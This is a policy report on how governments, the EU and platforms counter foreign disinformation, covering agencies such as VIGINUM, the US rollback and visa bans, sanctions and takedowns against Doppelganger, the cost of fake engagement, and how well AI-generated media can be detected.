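National governments are mainly responsible for countering foreign disinformation aimed at their own publics. Several have created specialist agencies, and the EU, the G7 and NATO help governments warn one another. The sharpest disagreement is between the United States and its European allies. Since 2025 the Trump administration has closed or cut back the American units that did this work and barred several Europeans whom it accuses of censoring Americans from entering the country.

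### Watching, warning and acting

The table compares four bodies. It draws on *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026), a briefing by the advocacy group Alliance4Europe, and an annual review of the EU's work (EEAS, 2026).

| Body | What it looks for | What it does | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGINUM (France) | Foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or other coordinated deception | Detects operations, names them publicly and warns the public | Can't remove content, investigate domestic actors or rule on whether a claim is true |
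| Psychological Defence Agency (Sweden) | Manipulative behaviour by foreign actors | Analyses operations and warns about them | Can't examine domestic actors |
| National Centre for Information Defence (UK) | Disinformation from hostile states | Will "detect, attribute and disrupt" | Not yet defined |
| EEAS (EU) | Foreign manipulation aimed at the EU and its partners | Records and exposes incidents, and alerts governments | Can't impose sanctions, which member states must agree |

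VIGINUM's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, says the agency is wary of being compared to Orwell's Ministry of Truth. Its mandate therefore depends on how an operation works, regardless of its message. An operation can qualify even if its content is true, as under the EU's definition of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). A French politician who lies under their own name is outside VIGINUM's remit.

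VIGINUM can't remove anything, so others have to act on its findings. During France's local elections in 2026, it flagged four foreign incidents, and its partners blocked nearly 200 accounts. Arcom, the French media regulator, has stronger powers. It has issued formal notices requiring Meta, Telegram and X to block the accounts of Russian media under EU sanctions, EU DisinfoLab reported on 2 December 2026. The platforms had left earlier letters unanswered or had only stopped the content from earning money. This separation keeps the analysts who decide whether an operation is foreign from also deciding what the public may see, but it causes delay because they must persuade someone else to act.

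Specialist agencies don't always notice an operation first. Sweden's central bank was the first to spot a recent AI-run network for hire on X. Finland's government depends on the national broadcaster to reach the public because people trust official bodies less, according to Alliance4Europe. The Netherlands has no dedicated unit, but the OECD has set out how it could build one, drawing on the French, Lithuanian and Swedish models.

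### Britain's undefined centre

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the National Centre for Information Defence at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. MPs on the Foreign Affairs Committee had recommended such a centre in March, in *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026). Seven departments shared responsibility for countering disinformation when Burnham took office, according to *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. Burnham abolished one of them, the technology department, in his first week.

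The British plan differs from the French model in promising to "disrupt" operations. Sophie Williams-Dunning, a RUSI analyst whom Martin quotes, says that VIGINUM has no explicit mandate for disruption and that Burnham's language suggests something closer to "defending forward", a military term for confronting attackers before they reach their target. Britain already has tools for this. It has seized domains and imposed sanctions, and it has used offensive cyber operations against Islamic State propaganda. But different bodies hold these powers, and the government has not said which powers the centre could use.

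Foreign interference has been a specific offence in Britain since 2023. Prosecutors must meet a high standard of evidence that a foreign power was behind the conduct, which Williams-Dunning says is one reason the offence has been hard to use. A centre that gathered better evidence of foreign control could make prosecutions easier, though much of that evidence might come from intelligence that the government would not want to reveal in court.

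In October, Pryce's *It's the Networks, Stupid* (2026) called the centre a good idea but urged the government to agree its precise role quickly. On 19 November, Alliance4Europe found that the centre's remit was still undefined. In December, Chatham House's *In the UK’s fight against foreign disinformation* (2026) described the centre as vital but argued that Britain must also make better use of its existing resources. The government must also decide who will oversee the centre. Williams-Dunning distinguishes between a centre inside the Cabinet Office, which is leading the initial work, and an agency accountable to Parliament. Parliamentary oversight would matter more for a body that disrupts operations than for one that only publishes reports, because a mistaken disruption could silence a real person.

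### How a warning travels

The EU's Rapid Alert System connects the EEAS with analysts in member governments. If French analysts find 40 websites that imitate newspapers in several EU countries, they can share the addresses through the system, and a Polish analyst might recognise the hosting company from an earlier campaign. The FIMI Situational Awareness Hub, a unit launched within the EEAS in 2025, combines such reports with the service's own analysis and is meant to turn them into early warnings and coordinated responses.

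The warning can reach Canada, Japan or the United States through the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism, which G7 leaders created in 2018. NATO members have their own channel, the Rapid Response Group, and the EEAS says it exchanges analysis and "real-time insights" with the alliance. Each government still decides whether to name the operator, ask platforms to act or leave the websites alone.

The EEAS and VIGINUM have agreed to use the same method of grouping incidents into "information manipulation sets" and to work towards clearer thresholds for attribution, so that both mean the same thing by a warning. In 2025 they and the British Foreign Office published a joint technical report on African Initiative, a Russian news agency that operates in Africa. Britain and Canada, though not members, have also signed security and defence partnerships with the EU that explicitly cover foreign manipulation.

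In 2025, the G7 mechanism began using a Collective Response Framework whose development the EEAS had led. It issued three public statements that year: in January on a covert Russian campaign, in August on Hong Kong's arrest warrants, and in September on Iranian repression abroad. It also monitored foreign manipulation before Moldova's election. The EEAS lists other activity, including more than 19,500 cases in its public disinformation database. These figures don't show how long a warning took to reach a partner or what the partner did with it.

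Alliance4Europe sees speed as the main weakness. When the town hall in the French city of Limoges caught fire during the protests of October 2026, the first claim in English that immigrants were responsible appeared nine minutes after the first report. Several governments could hardly complete an exchange in that time. Warnings between allies are probably more useful against accounts and websites that operators will reuse than against a single rumour.

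The European Democracy Shield, which the European Commission presented in November 2025, is a broader plan for protecting democratic institutions, not an agency. The EEAS, which helped to develop it, describes one of its external aims as protecting the integrity of the information environment. The EU's power over platforms comes mainly from the Digital Services Act, which allows the Commission to fine them. Britain has been more reluctant to use regulation against disinformation. In January 2026 Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, told a parliamentary inquiry that platforms were "just the medium" and defended a response based on sanctions, attribution and intelligence (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt defends sanctions-led response to disinformation, avoids platform regulation*). The MPs questioning him wanted Britain to move closer to the EU's approach.

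### The exercise in Bydgoszcz

The NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC) tested allied coordination in a three-day exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland. *AI Is Outpacing NATO’s Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, describes the scenario. NATO teams defended a fictional state, Perantsa, against Karti, an enemy played by Ukrainian specialists. The attackers caused power cuts, flooding and a banking failure while running AI-generated social media campaigns with messages such as "Perantsa can't help, but Karti does."

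A message like that exploits a real failure, and a correction won't persuade people without electricity that their government is coping. The best answer is to restore the power and tell people accurately when it will return, which requires engineers and spokespeople to work from the same facts.

The NATO teams won narrowly, defending the infrastructure in two of the three scenarios, but their coordination was poor. Lieutenant Colonel Yvonne Rotter, who directs the German armed forces' Centre for Digitalization, said ministries tended to work "beside each other but not with each other" and sometimes gave the public inconsistent messages. Some participants joined remotely from their home countries, and the teams struggled to synchronise responses across time zones. Rotter also found the Ukrainians faster, more creative and more skilled with AI.

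That comparison isn't entirely fair to the defenders, since attackers can choose when and where to strike. FDD treats the exercise as evidence that AI is outpacing NATO's methods, but the failures Rotter describes are mostly about people and procedures. Ministries that don't talk to each other would have had the same trouble with propaganda written without AI. The reported score also counts protected infrastructure, not how many citizens of Perantsa would have believed Karti, which would be hard to simulate.

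### The American change of course

The State Department's Global Engagement Center began in 2011 in response to terrorist propaganda online and later took on foreign disinformation. It closed in December 2024, under President Biden, after Congress declined to extend its mandate. The department moved its work to a new office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut down in April 2025, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*.

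On 5 February 2025 the new US attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI task force that countered covert foreign influence on American politics, according to CyberScoop (2025). She also gave lower priority to criminal cases against people who secretly work for foreign governments, as a law firm explains in JD Supra's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*. CISA, the cyber security agency, cut back its election security work the same year. The EU's research institute, EUISS (2025), points out that these changes followed documented foreign attempts to interfere in the 2024 American election.

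The United States then withdrew from joint work with its allies. In 2024 the State Department had signed memoranda with other governments on a common approach to foreign information manipulation. Meduza's *U.S. tells Europe it’s withdrawing from joint effort to combat foreign disinformation* (2025) cites an estimate that about 22 countries in Europe and Africa had joined. The department ended the European agreements in September 2025. The Independent (2025) quotes Darren Beattie, then its acting under-secretary for public diplomacy, as saying officials were proud of ending them.

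On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them all, including the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats in Helsinki, the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. Trump described membership of all 66 as contrary to American interests but gave no separate reason for each, so it is unclear from the order whether he objected to the Helsinki centre's work on disinformation or to something else. The United States remains in NATO, the G7 and the Five Eyes.

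The most confrontational measures target individuals. Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia describes them in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials responsible for censoring speech in the United States. The internal memorandum behind the policy also covered any other foreign national "complicit in" censorship, as well as their immediate family. By December the State Department had told consular officers to check the work histories of skilled-worker visa applicants for fact-checking, content moderation or efforts against disinformation, and to try to find anyone with such experience ineligible.

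On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X about $140 million for breaching transparency rules. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people, and on 23 December he barred five Europeans from the country:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, who had warned X's owner, Elon Musk, of penalties if the platform did not curb illegal content
- Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigned for platforms and advertisers to act on its research
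- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which had published "disinformation risk ratings" of news sites
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse to get content removed

Only Breton had held public office. Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident of the United States, and a court issued a temporary order to prevent his detention. The researchers' coalition that brought the case said some of its foreign members narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public because they feared losing their visas.

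Boasberg suspended the policy on 14 July 2026, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by discriminating between viewpoints. The ruling was preliminary, and the two sides have since been arguing over the order's scope, according to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) from the Knight Institute, which represents the coalition. The American government still wants to counter foreign propaganda and told its diplomats to do so in 2026, but Lawfare remarked that the office that could have coordinated the work no longer existed.

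Allies also feel the effects through the platforms, most of which are American. RUSI's *Tech Dependencies Undermine UK National Security* quotes a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who says it is now "much much harder" to defend against foreign fake accounts. He blames the US political climate around free speech and thinks many platforms there cooperate less than they did five years ago.

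### The case against government units

Rubio (2025) argued in *To Protect Free Speech, The Censorship-Industrial Complex Must Be Dismantled* that bodies like the GEC had nearly destroyed America's tradition of free speech. Other critics share this view.

Some argue that a government shouldn't judge truth, because it has an interest in the answer. Officials with the power to label a claim about a war or a vaccine as disinformation can also use the label on claims that embarrass them, and they will sometimes be wrong. American law also protects most false statements, partly to keep those in power from deciding which ones to punish.

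A government can suppress speech without ordering anyone to remove it. A platform that needs officials' goodwill may treat a request as an instruction. Financial pressure can have a similar effect. Two American outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued the State Department, alleging that it had supported organisations whose low ratings of news sites drove advertisers away. NCLA (2025), the legal group that represents them, said the outlets still suffered from the department's past actions and needed assurance that no future administration would revive the programmes.

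Critics also expect these units to exceed their mandates. The GEC was meant to counter foreign propaganda, but Newsday reports that it sometimes named American websites and accounts that it said were amplifying misinformation. When its funding ended, Rubio wrote, the department renamed the office and kept the same staff. If officials can get around a decision by Congress so easily, a promise to look only at foreigners offers little protection. *Burnham’s disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship* (Hurfurt, 2026) points to earlier British units that accused newspapers of spreading disinformation, and to military surveillance of MPs.

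The evidence against the GEC supports a narrower charge than Rubio's, that an office with a foreign mandate commented on domestic speech. That is a good reason for tighter limits, but naming an account is very different from silencing its owner. The argument about ratings is stronger because it describes how officials could harm a publisher without visibly deciding against it.

### The reply that the target is behaviour

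Defenders of these agencies say the agencies don't need to judge whether posts are true. Alliance4Europe describes the work as being about "tactics, not content". An analyst can establish that a website has copied a newspaper's design, or that one operator controls 500 accounts, without checking whether any of the posts are true. Removing a fake account doesn't silence the citizen it portrays, because that person doesn't exist. Alliance4Europe adds that large-scale manipulation harms free expression by drowning out real people.

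Public exposure also adds information to a debate without removing any, since readers who learn that a local news site belongs to a Russian operation can still read it. American Democrats also objected to the closure of the State Department office on strategic grounds, warning that it would cede the global information space to Russia and China.

Governments can set precise limits on the mandate of a body that counters disinformation. American intelligence set up a centre in 2022 to expose foreign operations, and "only foreign" ones, according to Just Security. RUSI's *Why the UK Now Needs a National Disinformation Agency* proposed in 2025 that a British agency should deal only with hostile state operations and have independent oversight. These safeguards address much of the criticism when an operation is clearly both foreign and deceptive, but many operations do not meet both conditions.

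### Cases where foreign and domestic actors mix

The French protests of October 2026 grew out of French grievances, and Alliance4Europe found no foreign involvement at the start. According to EDMO's *The greatest threat to European information integrity is coming from the U.S* (2026), the Pravda network then copied coverage of the protests into many languages, and Reuters reported an internal EU assessment that a covert Russian network had tried to exploit the riots. This is a fairly easy case because an agency could expose the covert network without acting against the protesters.

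It could do much less about how the story changed abroad. Alliance4Europe found that 13.8% of English-language posts about the protests blamed migrants or Islam, compared with 2.9% of posts in French. The British activist Tommy Robinson was among those who spread the story abroad. Robinson is a real person posting under a well-known name, so a rule against deceptive behaviour doesn't cover his posts, even if they are misleading. Such a rule also doesn't cover what Robinson and Musk posted during the 2026 unrest in Belfast, when they amplified disinformation and calls to action after a stabbing.

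Romania's 2024 election is a harder case. Telegram groups coached users to exploit TikTok's algorithm on behalf of the nationalist candidate Călin Georgescu, whose account gained 98 million views in under three months. Alliance4Europe says the manipulation was visible in the behaviour, "whoever ran it". But a rule based on behaviour alone would also cover Romanians who organise online for a candidate they support. Hidden payment or fake identities would make the conduct deceptive, but coaching alone is close to ordinary politics, since campaign volunteers also coordinate their posts. An agency with VIGINUM's mandate would also need evidence of foreign involvement before it could act, and by then the vote might be over.

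Location is a poor substitute for such evidence. After the riots that followed the Southport murders in 2024, only six of the top 20 Telegram channels spreading riot content were based in the UK. Much of the content therefore came from abroad, but this doesn't show that a foreign state sent it. A commercial network run mainly from Benin and Nigeria supplied fake accounts in the Dutch, Hungarian and Swedish elections, and Martin cites a *New York Times* report that a private Israeli firm has begun to run largely autonomous AI influence campaigns. A mandate restricted to hostile states might exclude both operators until someone showed that such a state was the customer.

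The *Rycroft Review*, a British government review that RUSI quotes, calls the division between domestic and foreign work "almost completely irrelevant in dealing with this problem". That may be right about how manipulation spreads, but the division also protects civil liberties, as one of the few clear limits on what these agencies may do. Removing it would help analysts follow an operation across borders. It would also give the government a reason to monitor its own citizens' politics, as the critics predict.

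Even a neutral rule about behaviour will flag some real people. Suppose 100,000 accounts discuss a protest and 1% of them are fake. A detector that finds 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine accounts will flag 900 fakes and 990 real people. If a platform removed them all, most of the removed accounts would belong to real people who had only posted in an unusual pattern. Investigators can reduce the error by checking cases individually, but they may not have time to do this during a riot.

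The American visa case shows why a government's claim to target conduct rather than viewpoint needs checking. In court, the government defended the policy as a way to protect Americans' speech from coercion by foreign officials, according to the Knight Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*. The coalition's lawyers disputed that the five Europeans were working for foreign governments (Poynter, 2026). Boasberg accepted that the government might have a legitimate interest in excluding foreign officials who censor Americans. But he found that the policy targeted people whose work was "pro-moderation" and not those who did the same kind of work but argued for less moderation.

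One could test a counter-disinformation agency's neutrality by asking whether it would pursue the same network of fake accounts if they promoted the opposite view. VIGINUM's written mandate passes this test because it doesn't mention opinions. Its analysts still have to choose where to look, though, and a team that searched only for networks helping one party would find only those. EDMO's headline names the United States and the European far right as the greatest threat to European information integrity, which critics could easily read as a political judgement. An agency could let outsiders check its neutrality by publishing, after a delay, the cases it decided not to pursue as well as the operations it exposed.

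## Do takedowns, sanctions and public exposure stop influence operations?

Platforms can take down an influence operation's accounts, governments can sanction the people behind it, and either can expose it publicly. Each measure can delay the operator, raise its expenses or limit its access to an audience, but there is little evidence that any of them stops a state willing to keep funding the operation. Doppelganger, the Russian operation known for cloning newspaper websites, has faced all three, and the company behind it is still working.

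### The EEAS deterrence playbook

In March 2026 the EEAS published a plan for combining these measures, the FIMI Deterrence Playbook. It starts from the idea that a sponsor weighs costs against benefits. A sponsor has reason to continue an operation as long as

V > C + p × F

V is what the operation is worth to the sponsor, C is the cost of running it, p is the chance of punishment and F is the damage the punishment would do. This formula fits the EEAS's argument, though the EEAS doesn't use one itself. Takedowns raise C because the operator has to replace whatever the platforms remove. Sanctions and arrests raise p and F, and V falls when the public recognises manipulation.

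The next step is to find the business that produces the content. The EEAS divides what that business needs into three layers and matches tools to each.

| Layer | What the operation needs | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Money, managers, contractors and front companies | Asset freezes, travel bans and arrests |
| Infrastructure | Domains, hosting, SIM cards, accounts and payment services | Bans on supplying sanctioned operators, seizure of servers, account removals |
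| Content | Posts, advertisements and ways to spread them | Platform rules, removal of illegal material, public exposure |

Suppose a contractor in Moscow runs 40 imitation newspapers through a hosting company in the EU. Investigators identify the contractor, and the member states unanimously agree to sanction it, so the hosting company has to drop it. The contractor comes back through a reseller, but the reseller's payments give investigators a new lead, and the EU can add the reseller to its sanctions list. Meanwhile, police raid the business that supplied SIM cards for the contractor's fake accounts, and platforms close the accounts. The contractor could replace the hosting, the SIM cards or the accounts fairly easily, but having to replace all of them repeatedly takes money and staff away from propaganda.

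Each tool has gaps. Sanctions require a named target. Police need evidence of a crime, but most manipulation is legal. The EU's Digital Services Act regulates platforms, so it doesn't reach the people running influence operations. The EEAS accepts that exposure alone does not stop these operations.

Governments already use most of these tools. The EU has listed about 150 people and organisations for information manipulation under its Ukraine sanctions, more than 50 under sanctions aimed at Russian destabilisation and 12 under its Belarus sanctions. In 2025 European police arrested seven people and dismantled a network behind 49 million fake accounts, but its customers had various illicit purposes, and the European External Action Service (EEAS) doesn't say how many ran influence operations. In a less encouraging EEAS example, Meta disrupted two campaigns in Africa whose operators had used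 fake accounts to carry on after the company's first removals.

The EEAS compares an influence operation to a house of cards that collapses when someone removes the right piece, but it concludes that stopping such activity completely is unrealistic. It doesn't report any operation's costs before and after a measure, so it is unclear whether they have risen enough to matter. Russia's budget for state-controlled media in 2026 is 146.3 billion roubles, about €1.56 billion, and the EEAS expects money for manipulation to grow with it. A sponsor with this much money can keep operating after losing many accounts. Suppliers may be easier to deter, since a hosting company that earns a few thousand euros from an operator could lose its whole European business.

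### The price of a fake crowd

Researchers can check the price of fake engagement, one ingredient of influence operations, by buying it. Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts did this for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). They set up 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 posts on non-political subjects and paid ten sellers to make the posts look popular.

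The sellers delivered 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, for a total of 99,045 interactions. The researchers put the total at over 100,000, perhaps because they also bought followers and didn't itemise them. They identified 30,011 accounts behind the activity. The stated cost was €252, or about a quarter of a cent per interaction.

That price may not be exact. The researchers also give €252 as the cost of a separate test with paid advertisements, where the itemised spending adds up to €251, so one of the totals could be a mistake. Even if the first purchase had cost three times as much, each interaction would still have cost less than a cent.

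The researchers counted the remaining interactions after four weeks and the remaining accounts after five.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake interactions still visible |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 83% or 68% (the text and the table disagree) |

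On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in the 2024 test. This average counts every platform equally and includes VKontakte, a Russian network. Without VKontakte, it is about 43%.

Removing an account often left its interactions in place. Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts but none of the interactions, and across the seven platforms nearly three-quarters of the interactions remained. The removals raised the price per lasting interaction from about 0.25 cents to about 0.35 cents. Many buyers probably don't need interactions to last four weeks, because a post has its best chance of spreading in its first few days. About 76.5% of the purchased activity arrived within 72 hours, down from 96% in 2024, and the researchers take the slower delivery as a sign of better defences.

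Reporting the fake accounts achieved little. After five weeks the researchers reported a sample of them, and no platform removed more than a quarter of the sample, with X removing 2.5%. These accounts had already escaped the platforms' own checks, so they were probably harder cases than average. TikTok removed the fake activity from posts the researchers sent it directly but left similar activity on other posts.

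Prevention worked better against comments bought for advertisements. Less than 1% of the comments the researchers ordered appeared on Facebook and none on TikTok, although Instagram showed more than three times the number ordered. TikTok removed hardly any fake accounts in the main test, so a platform's success with one defence may not extend to others.

The experiment also tested the playbook's advice to follow the money. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could trace only four of ten cryptocurrency payments all the way to the seller. One seller, apparently based in Russia, had received about $265,000 at a single address in 26 months. Any company subject to EU sanctions law that handled this seller's money may have been breaking that law, which gives investigators a possible way to cut the seller off.

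A fake like influences real people only if it makes a post look popular to them or leads the platform to show the post to more of them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues didn't measure either effect.

### What platforms did during elections

Alliance4Europe and its partners have logged how platforms responded to suspicious activity around several elections. The group campaigns for stricter enforcement and chooses which cases to publish, so its figures don't come from a random sample. The table includes most of these figures and one result from another organisation.

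| Case | Platform | What researchers found or reported | What the platform acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger, summer 2024 | X | 623 accounts | 1 in about six weeks |
| Poland, 2025 | X | 279 accounts | 4 after a month |
| Hungary, 2026 | Meta | 1,739 items | 73% |
| Hungary, 2026 | Google | 15 advertisements | None |
| Hungary, 2026 | TikTok | 105 accounts | None |
| Sweden, 2026 | X | 8,505 accounts | Fewer than 1% |
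| Five elections, 2024–2025 | TikTok | 735 accounts | 78.9% |

The Polish figure shows how few accounts X had caught by itself, not how it responded to complaints. *Illegal Doppelganger Operation* (Nazari, Voltsichina and Kryvenko, 2025) identified 279 accounts that had posted between 4 March and 4 April. X had suspended four of them by 5 April, before the researchers reported them. When the researchers reported the accounts on 13 and 14 April, 54 were already gone. X's reporting tool failed for another 130, and for the remaining 95, X replied that it had found no legal grounds for removal.

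In the 2024 case, by contrast, X had already taken down about half of the 1,236 posts when researchers flagged the operation in July, but by 23 August it had suspended only one of the 623 remaining accounts, according to Alliance4Europe's *Fool Me Once*. As in the buying experiment, the platform's own systems caught far more than outside reports did.

Closing all 279 Polish accounts promptly might not have cost the operators much. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that a fake X account cost just over one cent on average, so 279 replacements would cost less than €4. Some of the accounts dated back to 2011 and would probably cost more to replace, but the price of accounts alone is unlikely to deter a state.

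Meta did much better in Hungary. *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta usually responded within a day, and within one or two hours on election day. It removed 73% of all items that the research institute Political Capital reported, and 61% of the advertisements. Meta bans all political advertising in the EU, including true and domestic advertisements, so neither figure measures how much foreign disinformation it removed. The 15 advertisements that Google left up promoted a petition by Hungary's own government.

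Even a high removal rate may not interrupt a campaign. A Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures") ran 121 advertisements for five AI-generated videos, which promoted a small party and attacked the main opposition candidate in one constituency. The party denied any connection. Meta repeatedly stopped individual advertisements, but in 111 of 116 cases a new one for the same video appeared by the day after the previous one ended. The page had at least one active advertisement at all times for 50 days. Voltsichina and colleagues describe Meta's removals as a continuing burden on the operators rather than a barrier.

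The same weakness let a second page, one day old, start running a war video the day after Meta had finished removing it from another page. The video ran for almost four weeks and reached 76,831 accounts, in a constituency with about 76,000 registered voters, though those accounts did not necessarily belong to local voters. The opposition candidate won the seat. Software that compared new advertisements with videos Meta had already removed could have caught these copies. Nobody has identified who ran the pages, so the operators may have been domestic, and the EU would have had no one to sanction.

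TikTok's response to reported accounts may depend on the type of violation alleged. It found no violation among the 105 Hungarian accounts that researchers accused of secretly acting together, and it didn't explain what it had checked. But it removed 78.9% of the 735 accounts that Democracy Reporting International, a research group, reported for impersonating parties or candidates. A moderator can check for impersonation by comparing an account with the real one, but has to examine many accounts together to detect coordination.

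Timing can matter as much as the number of removals. In Sweden, X took six days to remove fake news videos from Operation Overload, and their audience had peaked by then. If a video gets 95% of its views in the first five days, removing it on the sixth prevents at most 5%. According to Alliance4Europe, Bluesky now removes the operation's videos before they gain an audience. Faster action is therefore possible, at least on a smaller platform.

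### Did Doppelganger end or move?

The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency (SDA), the Russian company behind Doppelganger, in July 2023, but its advertisements continued to run on Meta's platforms. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimates that they drew more than 123,000 clicks in the EU after the sanctions and earned Meta at least $338,000. On those estimates, the SDA paid about $2.75 per click, roughly a thousand times the price of a fake interaction. Blocking an operator's advertising is therefore likely to hurt it more than deleting its cheap accounts, because real people's attention is much harder to replace.

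The SDA seems to have weakened somewhat since then. In 2025 the EEAS found Doppelganger's activity stable or slightly lower, with fewer imitation web domains and no sign of its usual methods on Meta. Sanctions and takedowns could explain this, but so could a decision to spend the money elsewhere.

The operation continued on X but changed its method. In Poland, its accounts linked to real articles from Polish media and added comments that suited Russia, so it didn't need cloned websites. Researchers published their findings in April 2025, Polish media covered them widely, and X acknowledged receiving them. Nazari, Kubs and colleagues (2025), in *The Masquerade Continues*, then counted another 321 Polish posts from 11 April to 21 May that followed the same pattern. The posts had about 1.2 million views, of which at least 271,000 came from the operation's own accounts.

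Bluesky, by contrast, acted to end the operation on its platform after a report in January 2025 led to talks with its safety staff. Exposure helped in that case because it gave useful evidence to a company willing to act on it.

Leaked documents suggest that the SDA has also expanded into other work. VSquare, an investigative outlet, describes files that cover the company's operations throughout 2025 and its plans for 2026, and show senior Kremlin officials directing them. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* connects the company to a fake news video, seen millions of times, which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought his mother a flat. According to JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia*, the tools listed in the files on Armenia include street protests and sabotage as well as cloned websites.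 A contractor's plans may exaggerate what it can do, but these suggest that sanctions have not put the SDA out of business.

Pressure probably made Doppelganger's original method less useful, but its operators seem to have kept their sponsor and found other methods. The SDA might have done more without the sanctions and takedowns, but no one can observe what would have happened.

### Does publicity help the operators?

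A contractor like the SDA has to satisfy the officials who pay it as well as mislead foreigners. After studying more than 3,000 leaked documents from the company, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, concluded that others had overestimated Doppelganger's impact. They also found that countermeasures had not had their intended effects, and that the SDA had used them to strengthen its own position. For example, a contractor could cite a Western minister's warning about a dangerous Russian campaign in its next budget request. Alarmed publicity can therefore raise V, the term in the formula for the value that the sponsor sees in the operation.

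Publicity can also carry a false story to people who would never have seen it. Suppose a fake video would reach another 10,000 people and persuade 1% of them, or 100 people. A public warning halves that number, so 50 fewer people are misled. But news coverage of the warning reaches 500,000 people, and 0.02% of them, another 100, believe the story despite the correction, so the warning does more harm than good. If the video had been about to reach a million people, the same warning would have kept 5,000 from being misled while misleading 100 others. These rates are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure, but the example shows why NATO often prefers not to respond to small operations.

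The case for naming operations is that secrecy also has drawbacks. The EU can't sanction a company that nobody has identified, and editors can't avoid a fake source they haven't heard of. Small operations also sometimes grow suddenly. Nazari and colleagues point out that Operation Overload became much more visible after Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. promoted its content. An early warning might have prevented this if the two men had seen and believed it.

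Governments have options between silence and full publicity, such as sending account names and web addresses privately to platforms, or publishing an operation's methods and sponsor without repeating its most persuasive stories. Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, proposes judging the strength of the evidence separately from the harm the operation could do. Analysts might then urgently monitor a serious threat on weak evidence, but only record a trivial one even when the evidence is strong. After each response, they would check whether it had spread the story or merely led the operators to adapt. Scala hasn't tested the scheme on real operations, but this check would address the main complaint about publicity. Exposure reports could also estimate how many real people saw the material, which would make the reports less useful to contractors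 seeking credit for an operation.

### What is still missing from the figures

Researchers can now measure how many known accounts a platform removes, how quickly it acts, what fake engagement costs and roughly how many views a campaign gets, but nobody knows how many accounts they have missed. Two teams could estimate the total by searching separately. If one found 200 accounts, the other found 150 and 60 were on both lists, the estimate would be about 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to find the most obvious fakes.

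The operators' costs are even harder to find out. Leaked budgets offer some clues, but to test deterrence, researchers would need to know how much an operation spent per real reader before and after a takedown, sanction or public exposure, and how long it took to rebuild. They would also need view counts that exclude the operation's own accounts, and surveys of whether the remaining viewers believed what they saw.

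The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison group. When an operation shrinks after a takedown, it might have shrunk anyway because an election had ended or a contract had run out. Platforms often have more reports than their staff can handle, so they could review batches of similar accounts in random order and compare how far posts from the early and late batches had spread. This would leave some fake accounts online for a few extra days, but such delays already happen on some platforms and go unstudied.

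## Can AI-generated content be reliably detected, marked or traced?

AI-generated content can't be reliably detected, marked or traced if the person who made it wants to hide its origin. Platforms and fact-checkers have three techniques. A detector is a model that examines a finished file for traces of AI. A watermark is a signal that a generator builds into its output for software to find later. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, stating where the file came from and how it was edited. Detectors don't require the maker's cooperation, but watermarks and provenance records work only if the maker's tools add them and nobody removes them.

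### Detectors

Developers train a detector on real and fake examples. The detector learns the traces that particular generators leave, so it may do badly on a newer generator or an unfamiliar kind of fake.

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, measured how much this matters. From 88 websites, they collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possible fakes. The table gives each detector's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

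| Material | Best open-source detector, original test data | The same detector, real-world material | Best commercial detector, real-world material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

The best commercial detectors were 78% accurate on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure is probably inflated, because the analysts used commercial detectors to help settle some of the labels. But the material was harder to classify than an ordinary social media feed, since people mostly submitted items they couldn't judge themselves.

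Some detector weaknesses would be easy to exploit. Background music lowered the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18%, and video detectors did much worse when only some of the faces were fake. An operator who can query a detector could also use the evasion methods that work against other classifiers.

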